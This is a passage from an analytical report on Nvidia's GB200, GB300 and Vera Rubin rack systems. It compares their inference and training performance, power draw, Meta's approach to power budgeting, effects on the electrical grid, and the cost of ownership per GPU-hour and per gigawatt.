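In the middle of the speed range, the rack can spread the experts over 32 GPUs and keep the traffic on NVLink. At the fastest speeds, both machines used only eight GPUs for the experts, so the rack's larger NVLink domain didn't help. The peak of 4.39 is interpolated, which makes it less certain than a measured value. The nearest rack runs that SemiAnalysis lists were at 91 and 164 tokens a second.

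Results for a newer model are less favourable to the rack. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, generating text on a GB300 rack cost about a seventh as much as on B200 servers at the slowest of three speeds, with nearly 1,000 conversations running at once. At the two faster speeds, it cost 12 to 20% more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that, compared with the B200, generating text at 200 tokens a second costs about the same on the GB300 rack, 175% more on the GB200 rack, and 34% less on the B300 server.

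These cost comparisons are rough. Racks often use separate GPUs to process prompts and generate answers. SemiAnalysis warns that its cost figures for such set-ups count only one of the two groups, so they are not directly comparable with figures for set-ups where the same GPUs do both.

Without a speed target, the rack's advantage disappears. In NVIDIA's published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that companies run on their own hardware, 288 GPUs in GB300 racks produced about 8,700 tokens a second each with DeepSeek R1, while the eight GPUs in a B300 server produced about 8,800 each. On a video-generation model, NVIDIA lists about 7% less output per GPU for a GB300 rack than for the server.

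At least with a model like DeepSeek R1, the rack should therefore have little or no advantage in the text-generation part of reinforcement learning, which developers can run in large batches.

### Vera Rubin against GB200

Vera Rubin is two to five times as fast as the GB200 in published tests, but its GPUs, memory and NVLink all improved together, so the gain from the link alone is unknown. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf training tests, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs, 2.7 times as fast as on the same number of GB200 GPUs. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 72 GPUs of each type, Rubin was 1.9 times as fast. CoreWeave calculated these ratios from published results, and MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, did not verify them.

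Morgan Stanley's price estimate for a Vera Rubin rack is about 2.5 times Patel and Nishball's for a GB200 rack. Training per dollar of purchase price therefore improves slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and gets worse for the small model. The comparison with the GB300 is similar. Nvidia reported up to twice the training speed per GPU, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, and the price is just under twice as high.

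The gain is larger in work that depends on memory bandwidth. According to Mynavi News, Cognition, an AI coding company and CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer, measured 3.8 times the GB200's output per GPU in reinforcement learning and up to 4.8 times when running its own coding model. These are real workloads, but from one customer and one family of models.

### Has the copper backplane become reliable?

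In August 2025 Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the backplane was unreliable. Operators also complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to improve those tools and to make manufacturers test racks more strictly before delivery.

NVIDIA reported that its cloud partners trained on 8,192 GPUs in NVL72 racks for the June 2026 MLPerf round. By November, the largest runs used 10,240 GPUs, on both GB200 and GB300 racks. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 cluster at 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs.

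Benchmark runs are a weak test of reliability. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took about two minutes on 8,192 GPUs, while a full training run can last for months. The size of Colossus 2 is better evidence that operators find the backplane reliable enough to use, but it doesn't show how often the backplane fails.

Nvidia kept copper links between accelerators in Vera Rubin, and describes a backplane of up to four cable cartridges that arrive assembled and tested. Cognition ran production work within days of receiving its racks. That suggests installation has become easier, but the machines are too new for anyone to know how well the connections last.

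### Beyond one rack

A domain that extends beyond one rack needs optical links or more expensive copper cables, and the price of optics was an obstacle for Nvidia in 2024. Nvidia had designed a GB200 system with 576 GPUs on one NVLink network. Patel and colleagues expected it to have almost no customers. They estimated that its extra links would cost Nvidia $5.6 million, or $9,700 per GPU. At Nvidia's usual margin, buyers would pay $38,800 more per GPU, nearly as much as the $43,000 they paid for each GPU in a complete GB200 rack.

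BofA forecasts that the 144-GPU Rubin Ultra will cost 75% more per GPU than Vera Rubin. Rubin Ultra also doubles the memory, so we can't tell from these prices how much of the increase is due to linking more GPUs.

Google and Huawei already build much larger domains. Google's pods avoid one large layer of switches by linking each TPU directly to its neighbours. Google reported that its seventh-generation TPUs kept 96% of their ideal speed when a training job grew to 4,096 chips.

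Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 accelerators across several racks with optical links. If each accelerator had the same link bandwidth as a GB200 GPU and needed nine transceivers, the 2024 ratio, a single layer of switches would require 3,456 transceivers. The transceivers would draw about 104 kilowatts and cost about $2.9 million before any margin. Huawei's links run at a different speed, so this is only a rough guide to the cost of optics at that scale.

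Engineers are working on two ways to make optical links cheaper. One is to move the optical parts from plug-in modules into the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. Kohli argues that scale-up networks will have to do this because copper links have an even shorter reach at higher speeds. Nvidia already sells switches built this way for the network between racks.

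Operators can also replace some electronic switches with optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. These use little power, and because they work at any data rate, operators can keep them when they upgrade the transceivers. But they take time to change connections, so they suit predictable traffic.

*Opus* modelled the network between racks with optical instead of electronic switches and found that cost fell by a factor of 1.94 and power by a factor of 8.42, while training slowed by only 0.2%. The power saving is small compared with what the GPUs draw, since a 400-gigabit transceiver draws about 10 watts and a GB200 GPU is rated at 1,200 watts. *ACOS* (2026) proposes building such networks from many small, cheap optical switches and reports performance and cost competitive with existing designs.

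Optical switching could also help inside a scale-up domain. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* simulated 576 accelerators running models with up to 5 trillion parameters. In the simulation, the optical network produced text up to 65% faster for each user, and up to 119% more text per unit of energy, than an electronic network with a quarter of the full bandwidth between its switches. A full-bandwidth electronic network would be a stronger baseline but would cost more. Most of the paper's authors work for Salience Labs, a photonics company, and no one has built the system at that size.

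### When is a 72-GPU domain worth buying?

A rack costs only slightly more per GPU than a server, so it doesn't have to be much faster to pay for itself. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* put the ownership cost of a GB200 GPU at $1.86 an hour, 8% more than the $1.73 for a B200. The gap between a GB300 and a B300 was 2%, and their purchase prices may be even closer. An eight-GPU B300 server sells for about $550,000 in the United States, or $69,000 per GPU, the same as in the GB300 orders that Data Gravity saw.

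A company that trains large mixture-of-experts models should therefore usually buy the rack, since Nvidia's reported gains of 20 to 60% for most such models far exceed the extra cost. The rack is also better for serving these models to many users at moderate speeds. Buyers should test their own model first, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro results show the advantage can reverse.

The eight-GPU server is the better purchase for models that run well on eight GPUs, for batch work with no speed target, and for serving a few users very quickly. It also suits a site that can't supply 120 kilowatts to one cabinet or has no liquid cooling, where upgrading the building could cost more than a faster link would save.

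## How much power does a rack draw?

A GB200 NVL72 rack is rated at about 120 kilowatts and a GB300 rack at about 135. A Vera Rubin rack is rated at 227 kilowatts, or about 190 at a lower power setting. Actual draw is usually below the rating. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each set of 72 GPUs draws about 98 kilowatts in training, partly because Meta holds the GPUs below their maximum power. The network, supporting servers and cooling raise the total to about 136 kilowatts per set.

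### What the ratings add up to

Patel and colleagues estimated a GB200 rack's power draw by adding up its parts. A board with two GPUs and a CPU draws 2.7 kilowatts. A compute tray has two of these boards, plus fans, network cards and drives, and draws at most 6.3 kilowatts, so 18 trays draw up to 113.4 kilowatts. They put the whole rack at 123.6 kilowatts, including the loss from converting the building's alternating current to direct current.

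That leaves only 10.2 kilowatts for the nine switch trays and the conversion loss, which looks too low. Meta budgets 580 watts for each NVLink switch chip, so the rack's 18 switch chips alone would use 10.4 kilowatts. With Meta's conversion loss of about 4%, the parts add up to about 129 kilowatts. The trays probably don't all reach 6.3 kilowatts at once, which would explain why the rack's rating is lower than the sum.

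The published totals of 120, 123.6 and 132 kilowatts are easier to reconcile. A conversion loss of 3% would turn 120 into 123.7, so Nvidia's 120 and Patel's 123.6 may be the same load measured on either side of the power supplies. The 132-kilowatt total is for the version split across two cabinets, which has twice as many switch chips. Coincidentally, 132 kilowatts is also the most that a GB200 rack's power shelves can supply without their backups.

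For the GB300, Nvidia raised the GPU's rating from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Across 72 GPUs, that adds 14.4 kilowatts, nearly all of the rack's increase from 120 to 135 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reported Nvidia's estimate as 136 kilowatts.

NVIDIA gives a thermal design power of 227 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin rack in its documentation for power-management software, though only its partners can see the detailed rack specification. The server maker Supermicro also sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* said that nobody had published a rack power figure and used an estimate of 220 kilowatts from SemiAnalysis.

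The 227-kilowatt figure applies to Max-P, the higher of Nvidia's two default power settings. Max-P allows each GPU 2,300 watts for the greatest speed, and Max-Q allows 1,800 watts for the most work per watt. Chu and colleagues explain that the hardware is the same and that customers can choose any limit up to 2,300 watts. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, published by Tom's Hardware early in 2026, instead described the change from 1,800 to 2,300 watts as an increase in the chip's rating.

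Subtracting 500 watts for each of the 72 GPUs from 227 kilowatts gives 191 kilowatts for the lower setting. Chu and colleagues estimate that Max-P adds 20% to the rack's power, which implies 189 kilowatts for the lower setting. Spheron, a cloud company, lists about 190 and 230 kilowatts for the two settings, both from the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Spheron also warns about a figure of 166 kilowatts that has no primary source. That figure is probably 72 GPUs times 2,300 watts, which leaves out about 60 kilowatts for the rest of the rack.

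Power-shelf capacity, by contrast, overstates a rack's draw. A Vera Rubin rack has four 110-kilowatt shelves, one of them a spare, so the other three can supply 330 kilowatts. The rack is rated at about two-thirds of that.

| System | Limit per GPU | Rack rating | Rating per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 W | 120 kW | 1,667 W |
| GB200, split across two cabinets | 1,200 W | 132 kW | 1,833 W |
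| GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 W | 135 kW | 1,875 W |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower setting | 1,800 W | about 190 kW | about 2,640 W |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher setting | 2,300 W | 227 kW | 3,153 W |

The next increase in rack power is much larger. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold* reproduces an Nvidia roadmap with racks of up to 600 kilowatts in a new cabinet design called Kyber, which Nvidia plans to use for Rubin Ultra. If the 600 kilowatts applies to that system, it works out to about 4.2 kilowatts for each of its 144 GPUs.

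Such a rack needs a different electrical supply. Delivering 600 kilowatts at about 50 volts, the voltage inside a GB200 rack, takes 12,000 amps, five times what the GB200 needs. At 800 volts it takes 750 amps, so the copper can be much thinner and wastes less power as heat. Nvidia and its suppliers are developing 800-volt direct-current systems for Kyber.

Comparable rack ratings for Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's systems are scarce. The optical transceivers alone in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draw roughly 104 kilowatts, nearly as much as an entire GB200 rack.

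### What happens when someone measures

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares the rated power of H100 servers with the power they draw in training. It uses readings from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and from the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud's submissions to MLPerf. Each server had eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and the nine training runs used between one and 64 servers.

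The highest average in any run was 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating, and the highest momentary reading was 8.8 kilowatts. Even a stress test that fully loaded the GPUs and CPUs together settled at 8.4 kilowatts. Training the language model GPT-3 on 64 servers averaged 7.7 kilowatts per server, about the same as training a smaller language model on one.

A server draws less power when its GPUs have to wait for data. An image-recognition model with small batches kept the GPUs busy only 36% of the time, and the server averaged 4.6 kilowatts. With batches eight times as large, the server averaged 5.8 kilowatts.

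The chip and server ratings are both poor estimates of actual power draw. Eight H100s have a combined TDP of 5.6 kilowatts, 28% below the highest average draw, while the server's rating is 31% above it. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts power from the amount of arithmetic in each training step. Its average error was about 11%, compared with 27 to 37% for estimates based on TDP.

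A GB200 NVL72 rack could draw more than 76% of its rating. GPUs account for 72% of the rack's rating but only 55% of an H100 server's, and in training they stay close to their limits more of the time than drives and fans do.

The most useful rack measurements come from Meta, where Ardestani and colleagues ran a large language model on a GB200 rack and recorded its power every three seconds. They had to correct the readings because the sensors built into a rack's power supplies consistently read too high. An oscilloscope connected to the rack's input and the sensors on the electrical panel that feeds several racks both gave lower readings. The 70th percentile of a minute's power-supply readings came closest to the panel's figure, so Meta uses that percentile as the true draw.

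By that measure, a 36-GPU rack drew about 49 kilowatts with its GPUs limited to 1,020 watts, or 98 kilowatts for a pair of racks with 72 GPUs. With every part at its maximum, the pair would draw about 144 kilowatts. The reduced GPU limit accounts for some of the difference, so we can't tell from this measurement what an unrestricted GB200 rack draws in training.

Tom's Hardware reported an Nvidia example in which four GB300 racks had a combined allowance of 540 kilowatts and left as much as 170 kilowatts unused. With 170 kilowatts unused, the racks would average about 93 kilowatts each, 69% of their rating. The power went unused because some racks were working harder than others, so a large training job that uses all four at once would probably leave less unused.

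### How Meta budgets a rack

Meta's racks differ from Nvidia's standard design. The building has no chilled-water system, so Meta puts 36 GPUs in each of two linked racks, with two cooling racks beside each GPU rack. Every GPU has its own CPU instead of sharing one, which allowed Meta to fit twice as much scale-out bandwidth per GPU. The extra CPUs, network cards and switch chips add to the power draw.

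Meta had to set the power budget 6 to 12 months before it could buy the chips, using Nvidia's early specifications and its own simulations. The table gives the budget for one 36-GPU rack. The figure for network cards and other parts is the total minus the other lines, because Meta keeps some of those figures confidential.

| Part of a 36-GPU rack | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 36 × 960 W | 34.6 kW |
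| CPUs and their memory | 36 × 100 W | 3.6 kW |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 × 580 W × 90% | 9.4 kW |
| Storage, fans and management | sum of three items | 1.1 kW |
| Network cards, optics and other parts | remainder | 4.2 kW |
| Total inside the rack | | 52.8 kW |
| Total from the building's supply | adds conversion losses | 56.0 kW |
| **Provisioned power** | allows for parts peaking at different times | **49.2 kW** |

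The last step lowers the budget by about 12%, because the parts are very unlikely to peak at the same time. Meta had already assumed that some parts would run below full power, such as the drives at 60%. Without either adjustment, the rack would need 72 kilowatts, so the same site would hold about a third fewer racks.

### Why slower chips can do more work in total

The 960 watts in the budget is 80% of the GPU's 1,200-watt TDP. Meta chose it because the site's power supply was fixed and the aim was to get the most training out of it:

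total work = number of GPUs × speed of each GPU

number of GPUs = site power / power per GPU, including its share of the rack and network

Lowering the power limit slows each GPU but leaves power for more of them. The cluster does more work as long as speed falls by a smaller proportion than the total power per GPU. In Meta's simulations, going from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut a GPU's power by 17% but its training speed by only 5%. At 900 watts it lost 12% of its speed, and the cluster did less work than at 1,000.

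As a GPU's power limit is lowered, speed falls slowly at first because arithmetic is only part of the job. The GB200's memory bandwidth stays the same down to 1,000 watts and is 15% lower at 800 watts. Waiting for data from other GPUs takes just as long at any power limit. Matrix multiplications don't slow much unless they do more than about 1,500 operations per byte, because below that the chip rarely reaches its peak speed.

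The table gives Meta's plan for a site with a 150-megawatt budget for computing equipment, with an H100 cluster for comparison.

| GPU and power limit | GPUs that fit | Speed per GPU | Work by the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 700 W | 108,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 at 1,200 W | 74,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GB200 at 960 W | 86,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The lower limit allows 16% more GPUs, each about 4% slower, so the cluster does about 11% more work. Limits on the network switches kept Meta to 83,000 GPUs, so by the same arithmetic the finished cluster probably gained about 8%. That gain is relative to a planned 74,000-GPU cluster that Meta never built.

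The additional GPUs also cost money. Meta's plan uses 16% more GPUs to do 11% more work, so each unit of work needs slightly more hardware. That makes sense when electrical supply is scarce, as Ardestani and colleagues argue it now is. A company with plenty of power and few GPUs should run them at full power. So should a company that needs a single small job finished quickly.

Meta later recovered some of the lost speed by raising the limit from 960 to 1,020 watts after measurements showed there was room to do so. This made training 2 to 3% faster. Some electrical capacity was still idle because Meta had not been able to spread the racks evenly across the site's switchboards. More than half of the switchboards had at least 160 kilowatts to spare, but 13% had less than 50, and the fullest ones limit a job that spans all of them.

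Meta's control program, Dimmer, uses this spare capacity. It averages the load on each switchboard or panel over seven seconds and reduces the power of downstream GPUs once the average reaches 97% of the limit. The delay is safe because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. One of Meta's panels can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but trips within a minute at 40%.

Dimmer spreads each power reduction over many GPUs, because a training job runs only as fast as its slowest chip. It also slows small jobs before large ones. A server that loses contact with Dimmer returns to a safe power limit by itself. Dimmer increased the cluster's output by about a further 2%.

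Nvidia now sells similar software, called MaxLPS, and expects it to allow up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. That figure applies mainly to running finished models, and Nvidia acknowledges that training leaves less power to recover. In Nvidia's test with DeepSeek R1, limiting the GPUs to 1,000 watts reduced a GB300 rack's draw from 136 to 101 kilowatts without slowing it, according to Tom's Hardware. This fits Meta's finding about memory bandwidth, which often limits speed when a model generates text. Nvidia attributes the 136 and 101 kilowatt figures to Vera Rubin, but 136 kilowatts matches the GB300 and is far below either Vera Rubin setting.

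Chu and colleagues expect Vera Rubin's higher setting to increase speed by much less than the 20% it adds to rack power. Several large cloud companies and AI developers ran earlier GPUs below their maximum, so an operator short of power will probably choose the lower setting.

### When thousands of chips pause together

Large swings in power draw during training are a problem that averages don't show. The GPUs in a large job compute at the same time, stop to exchange results, then compute again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 50,000 H100s that draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging results. The drop takes milliseconds and can recur every few seconds. The pauses are longer when the job saves its progress or a machine fails.

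Power stations can't follow changes that fast. A quick gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would take one to three minutes to make up a 28-megawatt swing. In the meantime, the grid's voltage and frequency drift from their normal values, which can damage equipment. Regular swings can be worse than single ones if their frequency matches a natural oscillation of the grid. In 2019 a disturbance that repeated every four seconds spread between regional grids and damaged generators hundreds of miles away.

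Grid operators limit how quickly a large site's power demand may change and how strongly it may oscillate. They also worry about data centres disconnecting to protect their equipment. In July 2024 a transmission fault caused data centres in Northern Virginia drawing 1.5 gigawatts to disconnect at once, and the grid operator had to take emergency measures to prevent a wider blackout.

The simplest remedy is to give GPUs useless work when they would otherwise be idle. Meta runs a small program on every GPU that multiplies numbers at those times, drawing up to about 800 watts, and backs off when it detects that the real job needs the hardware. The program removed the power swings across a full-site training run and slowed the run by less than 3%. However, it wastes electricity, and Meta's site has to supply that extra power and remove the heat.

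According to Nvidia, the GB200 has settings that limit how fast a GPU's power draw can rise, keep it above a minimum, and delay its fall when work stops. For the GB300, Nvidia added energy storage to the rack's power supplies and reported that this cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. The same power supplies will be available for the GB200.

The storage consists of capacitors, which fill about half of the power supply and hold 65 joules per GPU, according to NVIDIA. That is about 4.7 kilojoules for the rack, enough to cover a drop of 100 kilowatts for 47 milliseconds. The capacitors can therefore smooth the fastest changes in power draw, but the GB300 still relies on power limits and wasted work to handle a pause of several seconds.

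Covering longer pauses requires batteries. If a rack's power draw suddenly fell by 100 kilowatts and the grid's supply had to fall steadily over 30 seconds, a battery would have to absorb 1,500 kilojoules, more than 300 times what the GB300's capacitors hold. That is only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, so the battery doesn't need to store much energy, but it has to charge and discharge very quickly.

Jensen and colleagues built a power unit that uses capacitors and coils to filter out changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds and a battery to handle the rest. Electronic circuits trigger the battery directly, because a software controller can take up to a second to detect a change in power. In their tests, the unit turned a sudden 80% drop in power into a decline over tens of seconds. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of a GB200 rack's power, so it is still unproven at rack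 scale.

A large battery at the site's entrance would also protect the grid. Jensen and colleagues object that it would not protect the wiring inside the building and that the owner would have to buy one large enough for the full site from the start. Both objections are fair, but Jensen and colleagues designed a competing approach.

### From 72 GPUs to a facility's megawatts

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Meta's planners allow 3 megawatts for each main switchboard, with 2.7 for computing equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other machinery. That gives a planned PUE of about 1.11, not counting any losses between the grid and the switchboard.

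| Step, for 72 GB200 GPUs | Power |
|---|---|
| Two GPU racks, 49.2 kW each | 98.4 kW |
| Four cooling racks | 3.2 kW |
| Switches that join the racks into a cluster | 11.1 kW |
| Storage, CPU servers and other support, at 10% of the GPU racks | 9.8 kW |
| **All equipment** | **122.5 kW** |
| **Facility, at a PUE of 1.11** | **136 kW** |

A cluster of 83,000 GPUs has about 1,150 such sets, which need 141 megawatts for equipment and 157 megawatts for the facility. Meta reserves another 10 megawatts for starting up the site, which brings the equipment total to 151 megawatts, about equal to its 150-megawatt budget.

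Meta's method gives 1,890 watts of facility power per GPU, compared with 2,604 watts for the same GPU using the allowance in Nvidia's reference design and a PUE of 1.25. Meta's figure is lower because the company limits the GPUs' power, assumes that the parts won't all peak together, and uses less power to cool the building. Someone who didn't know which method an operator used could misjudge the number of GPUs at a site by more than a third.

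PUE also depends on what counts as equipment. Meta counts its cooling racks as equipment, and counting them as overhead instead would raise the PUE to 1.14. Newkirk and colleagues point out that server fans count as equipment too, because they are behind the same meter. A liquid-cooled rack with fewer fans can therefore have a worse PUE than an air-cooled one while using less electricity overall.

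Cooling also takes more power in summer, and on some days Meta's cooling machinery briefly exceeded its planned share of power. Vera Rubin can use coolant at 45 degrees Celsius, which outdoor air can cool in many places without refrigeration. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year and one in Arizona to need it for much of the year.

Nvidia's figure for older sites is much less favourable. According to its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, only about 60% of the electricity from the grid may end up as useful AI work. That figure can't be converted directly into a PUE because it includes waste inside the racks. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells software that reduces the waste.

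Published plans for Vera Rubin differ even more than those for the GB200. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for 16 racks, or 313 kilowatts per rack. The GPU rack itself accounts for 227 kilowatts of that, leaving 86 for networking, storage, cooling and any safety margin. Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubin GPUs on 100 megawatts allows only 180 kilowatts per rack, even if nothing else at the site uses any power, which is less than the rack's rating at the lower setting.

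Nvidia's plan can therefore work only if most racks run well below their ratings most of the time. That is plausible for a site that serves users, but much less so for one that trains a single large model. Supermicro's design is the safer guide for training. It would power about 230,000 Rubin GPUs with a gigawatt, compared with 400,000 under Nvidia's plan.

### How much computing does a watt buy?

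The table shows each system's peak speed and memory bandwidth divided by its full power rating. Total processing performance (TPP) is for 8-bit arithmetic, and the Vera Rubin figures use the higher power setting.

| System | Rating | TPP per watt | Memory bandwidth per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 10.2 kW | 12 | 2.6 TB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 24 | 4.8 TB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 21 | 4.3 TB/s |
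| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 44 | 7.0 TB/s |

The GB200 does twice as much arithmetic per watt as the H100. Similarly, Meta expects its GB200 cluster to do 1.9 times as much training as an H100 cluster with the same power supply. The GB300 appears less efficient than the GB200 at 8 bits, but it reaches 32 TPP per watt at 4 bits.

Vera Rubin's large improvement also depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic it delivers only about 20 TPP per watt, less than the GB200. Developers who still train in 16 bits would gain little from the new rack's extra power, except where memory or the links between GPUs were the bottleneck.

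Training results fall between these two. In CoreWeave's MLPerf runs, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as the GB200, and its rack is rated for 1.9 times the power, so it did about 1.4 times as much training per rated watt. On the small Llama model it was only 1.9 times as fast, so training per rated watt did not improve. MLPerf's timings don't include power, so the true ratios could differ if one rack runs closer to its rating than the other.

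Nvidia advertises far larger gains. *What is Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI computing system* (Shrivastava) repeats the company's claim that Vera Rubin does ten times as much work per watt as Grace Blackwell while drawing about twice the power. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt in Nvidia's own measurements on coding agents.

Those results are for running models, not training them. Between the GB300 and Vera Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic per watt roughly doubled and memory bandwidth per watt rose by a factor of 1.6, so the hardware's peak figures can't explain a 30-fold gain. The ratio is probably that large because it was measured at a response speed the GB300 can barely reach, where its output per GPU falls sharply. The gain for a training cluster is likely to be closer to the 1.4 times in the DeepSeek-V3 test.

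## What does a rack cost to own, and what does a gigawatt of racks cost?

Owning a GB200 rack costs a large cloud company about $1.90 to $2.10 an hour per GPU, most of which repays the purchase price. A one-gigawatt data centre full of Vera Rubin racks costs about $47 billion to build and uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Renting costs much more than owning, and rents rose sharply in 2026.

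### The cost of one GPU-hour

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything an owner pays for a machine over its life, usually stated per accelerator-hour:

TCO per hour in use = (capital charge + hosting + electricity + upkeep) / (8,760 × share of hours in use)

The items on top are yearly amounts per accelerator, and a year has 8,760 hours. The capital charge repays the purchase price over the machine's life and adds a return on the money tied up in it. It works like a mortgage payment:

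capital charge = purchase price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the machine's life in years. If r is zero, the charge is the price divided by n.

A GB200 rack with its share of networking and storage costs $3.9 million, or $54,167 per GPU. Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, the purchase price comes to $1.24 per GPU-hour. This excludes the return on capital, the building, electricity and idle time.

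A useful benchmark for the return is the 5.9% CoreWeave paid on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, as reported in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). At that rate, the capital charge is $1.46 an hour.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that buildings, plant and other non-computing items cost $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. A GB200 GPU's share of the rack's power rating is 1,667 watts, so its share of that spending is about $23,300. A separate Epoch AI cost model puts the yearly cost at 13% of such spending, or $0.35 an hour per GPU. With that model's PUE of 1.14 and average electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GPU running at its full rating uses $0.16 of electricity an hour. The figure for upkeep, 2% of the purchase price a year, is a guess.

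The table also shows the calculation for an eight-GPU H100 server, which Patel and Nishball put at $250,000 with networking and storage in August 2025. Both calculations assume a five-year life and a machine that is never idle.

| Cost per GPU-hour | H100 server | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price over five years | $0.71 | $1.24 |
| Return on capital at 5.9% | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| Hosting | $0.26 | $0.35 |
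| Electricity | $0.12 | $0.16 |
| Upkeep (a guess) | $0.07 | $0.12 |
| **Total, before rounding** | **$1.30** | **$2.09** |

The GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own per GPU as an H100, which matches Patel and Nishball's ratio. The ratio for capital cost alone is slightly higher, at 1.6 to 1.7, because a GPU's price rises more from one generation to the next than the cost of housing and powering it. Patel and Nishball put the H100's ownership cost at $1.42 an hour. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026) put the GB300's ownership cost at about 70% above the H100's.

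The $2.09 is higher than SemiAnalysis's $1.86 for a hyperscaler, but a longer rack life could explain the difference, since the calculation gives $1.88 if the rack lasts six years instead of five. Epoch AI's model gives $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, which is $1.62 per GPU-hour if a GPU takes up 1.67 kilowatts, or $1.81 if it takes up SemiAnalysis's all-in 1.87. Epoch AI took its server prices from SemiAnalysis, so these similar estimates are not fully independent.

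An hourly cost converts directly into the cost of a training run. Patel and Nishball calculated that pre-training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens with H100s costs $1.95 per million tokens, or about $29 million in total. This excludes the experiments and failed runs before the final successful one. Between January and December 2024, better software alone cut the cost of training GPT-3 on the same H100s from $218,000 to $162,000.

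### Life, interest and idle time

The life of the machine matters most. The table gives the capital charge per GPU-hour for the same $54,167.

| Life | No return | 5.9% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.06 | $2.31 | $2.49 | $2.71 |
| 5 years | $1.24 | $1.46 | $1.63 | $1.84 |
| 6 years | $1.03 | $1.25 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 7 years | $0.88 | $1.10 | $1.27 | $1.49 |

Cutting the life from five years to three adds $0.85 an hour at 5.9%, more than hosting, electricity and upkeep together. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

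Real borrowers face the interest rates in the table. Nishball and colleagues put the rate for a leading neocloud at about 10% in July 2026 if no hyperscaler guarantees its revenue. Asianet Newsable reported in October that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds had approached 15%. Raising the rate from 5.9% to 10% adds only $0.17 an hour, but neoclouds have thin margins. In Nishball and colleagues' model, raising the borrowing rate from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Lenders also finance only 70 to 80% of the equipment, and the investors who put up the rest expect a higher return.

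Borrowing has become more expensive for the largest companies too. According to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $194 billion of debt in 2026 through 7 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and 86% of the 2026 bonds were trading at higher yields than when issued.

Idle time raises the cost per useful hour from $2.09 to $2.62 if the GB200 works 80% of the time, and to $3.49 if it works 60% of the time. Epoch AI's model also includes a "utilisation" of 71%, which is the average share of the site's power capacity in use. A figure below 100% here reduces the electricity bill without changing the number of useful hours, so it lowers the cost per useful hour.

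Some of the idle time comes before the machine does any work. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that equipment takes four to five months after it arrives to produce its first output. Over a five-year life, losing four and a half months raises the cost of each remaining hour by about 8%. Huang was introducing a product, DSX POD, that Nvidia expects to cut the wait to about one month.

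### The bill for a gigawatt

Bernstein's June 2026 estimate, which 卜 reported, starts from the share of a site's power that reaches the racks:

1,000 MW × 78% = about 780 MW for racks

780 MW / 220 kW = about 3,550 racks (Bernstein's unrounded count is 3,557)

3,557 × $9.1 million = about $32.3 billion

$32.3 billion + $15 billion for land, buildings and plant = $47.3 billion

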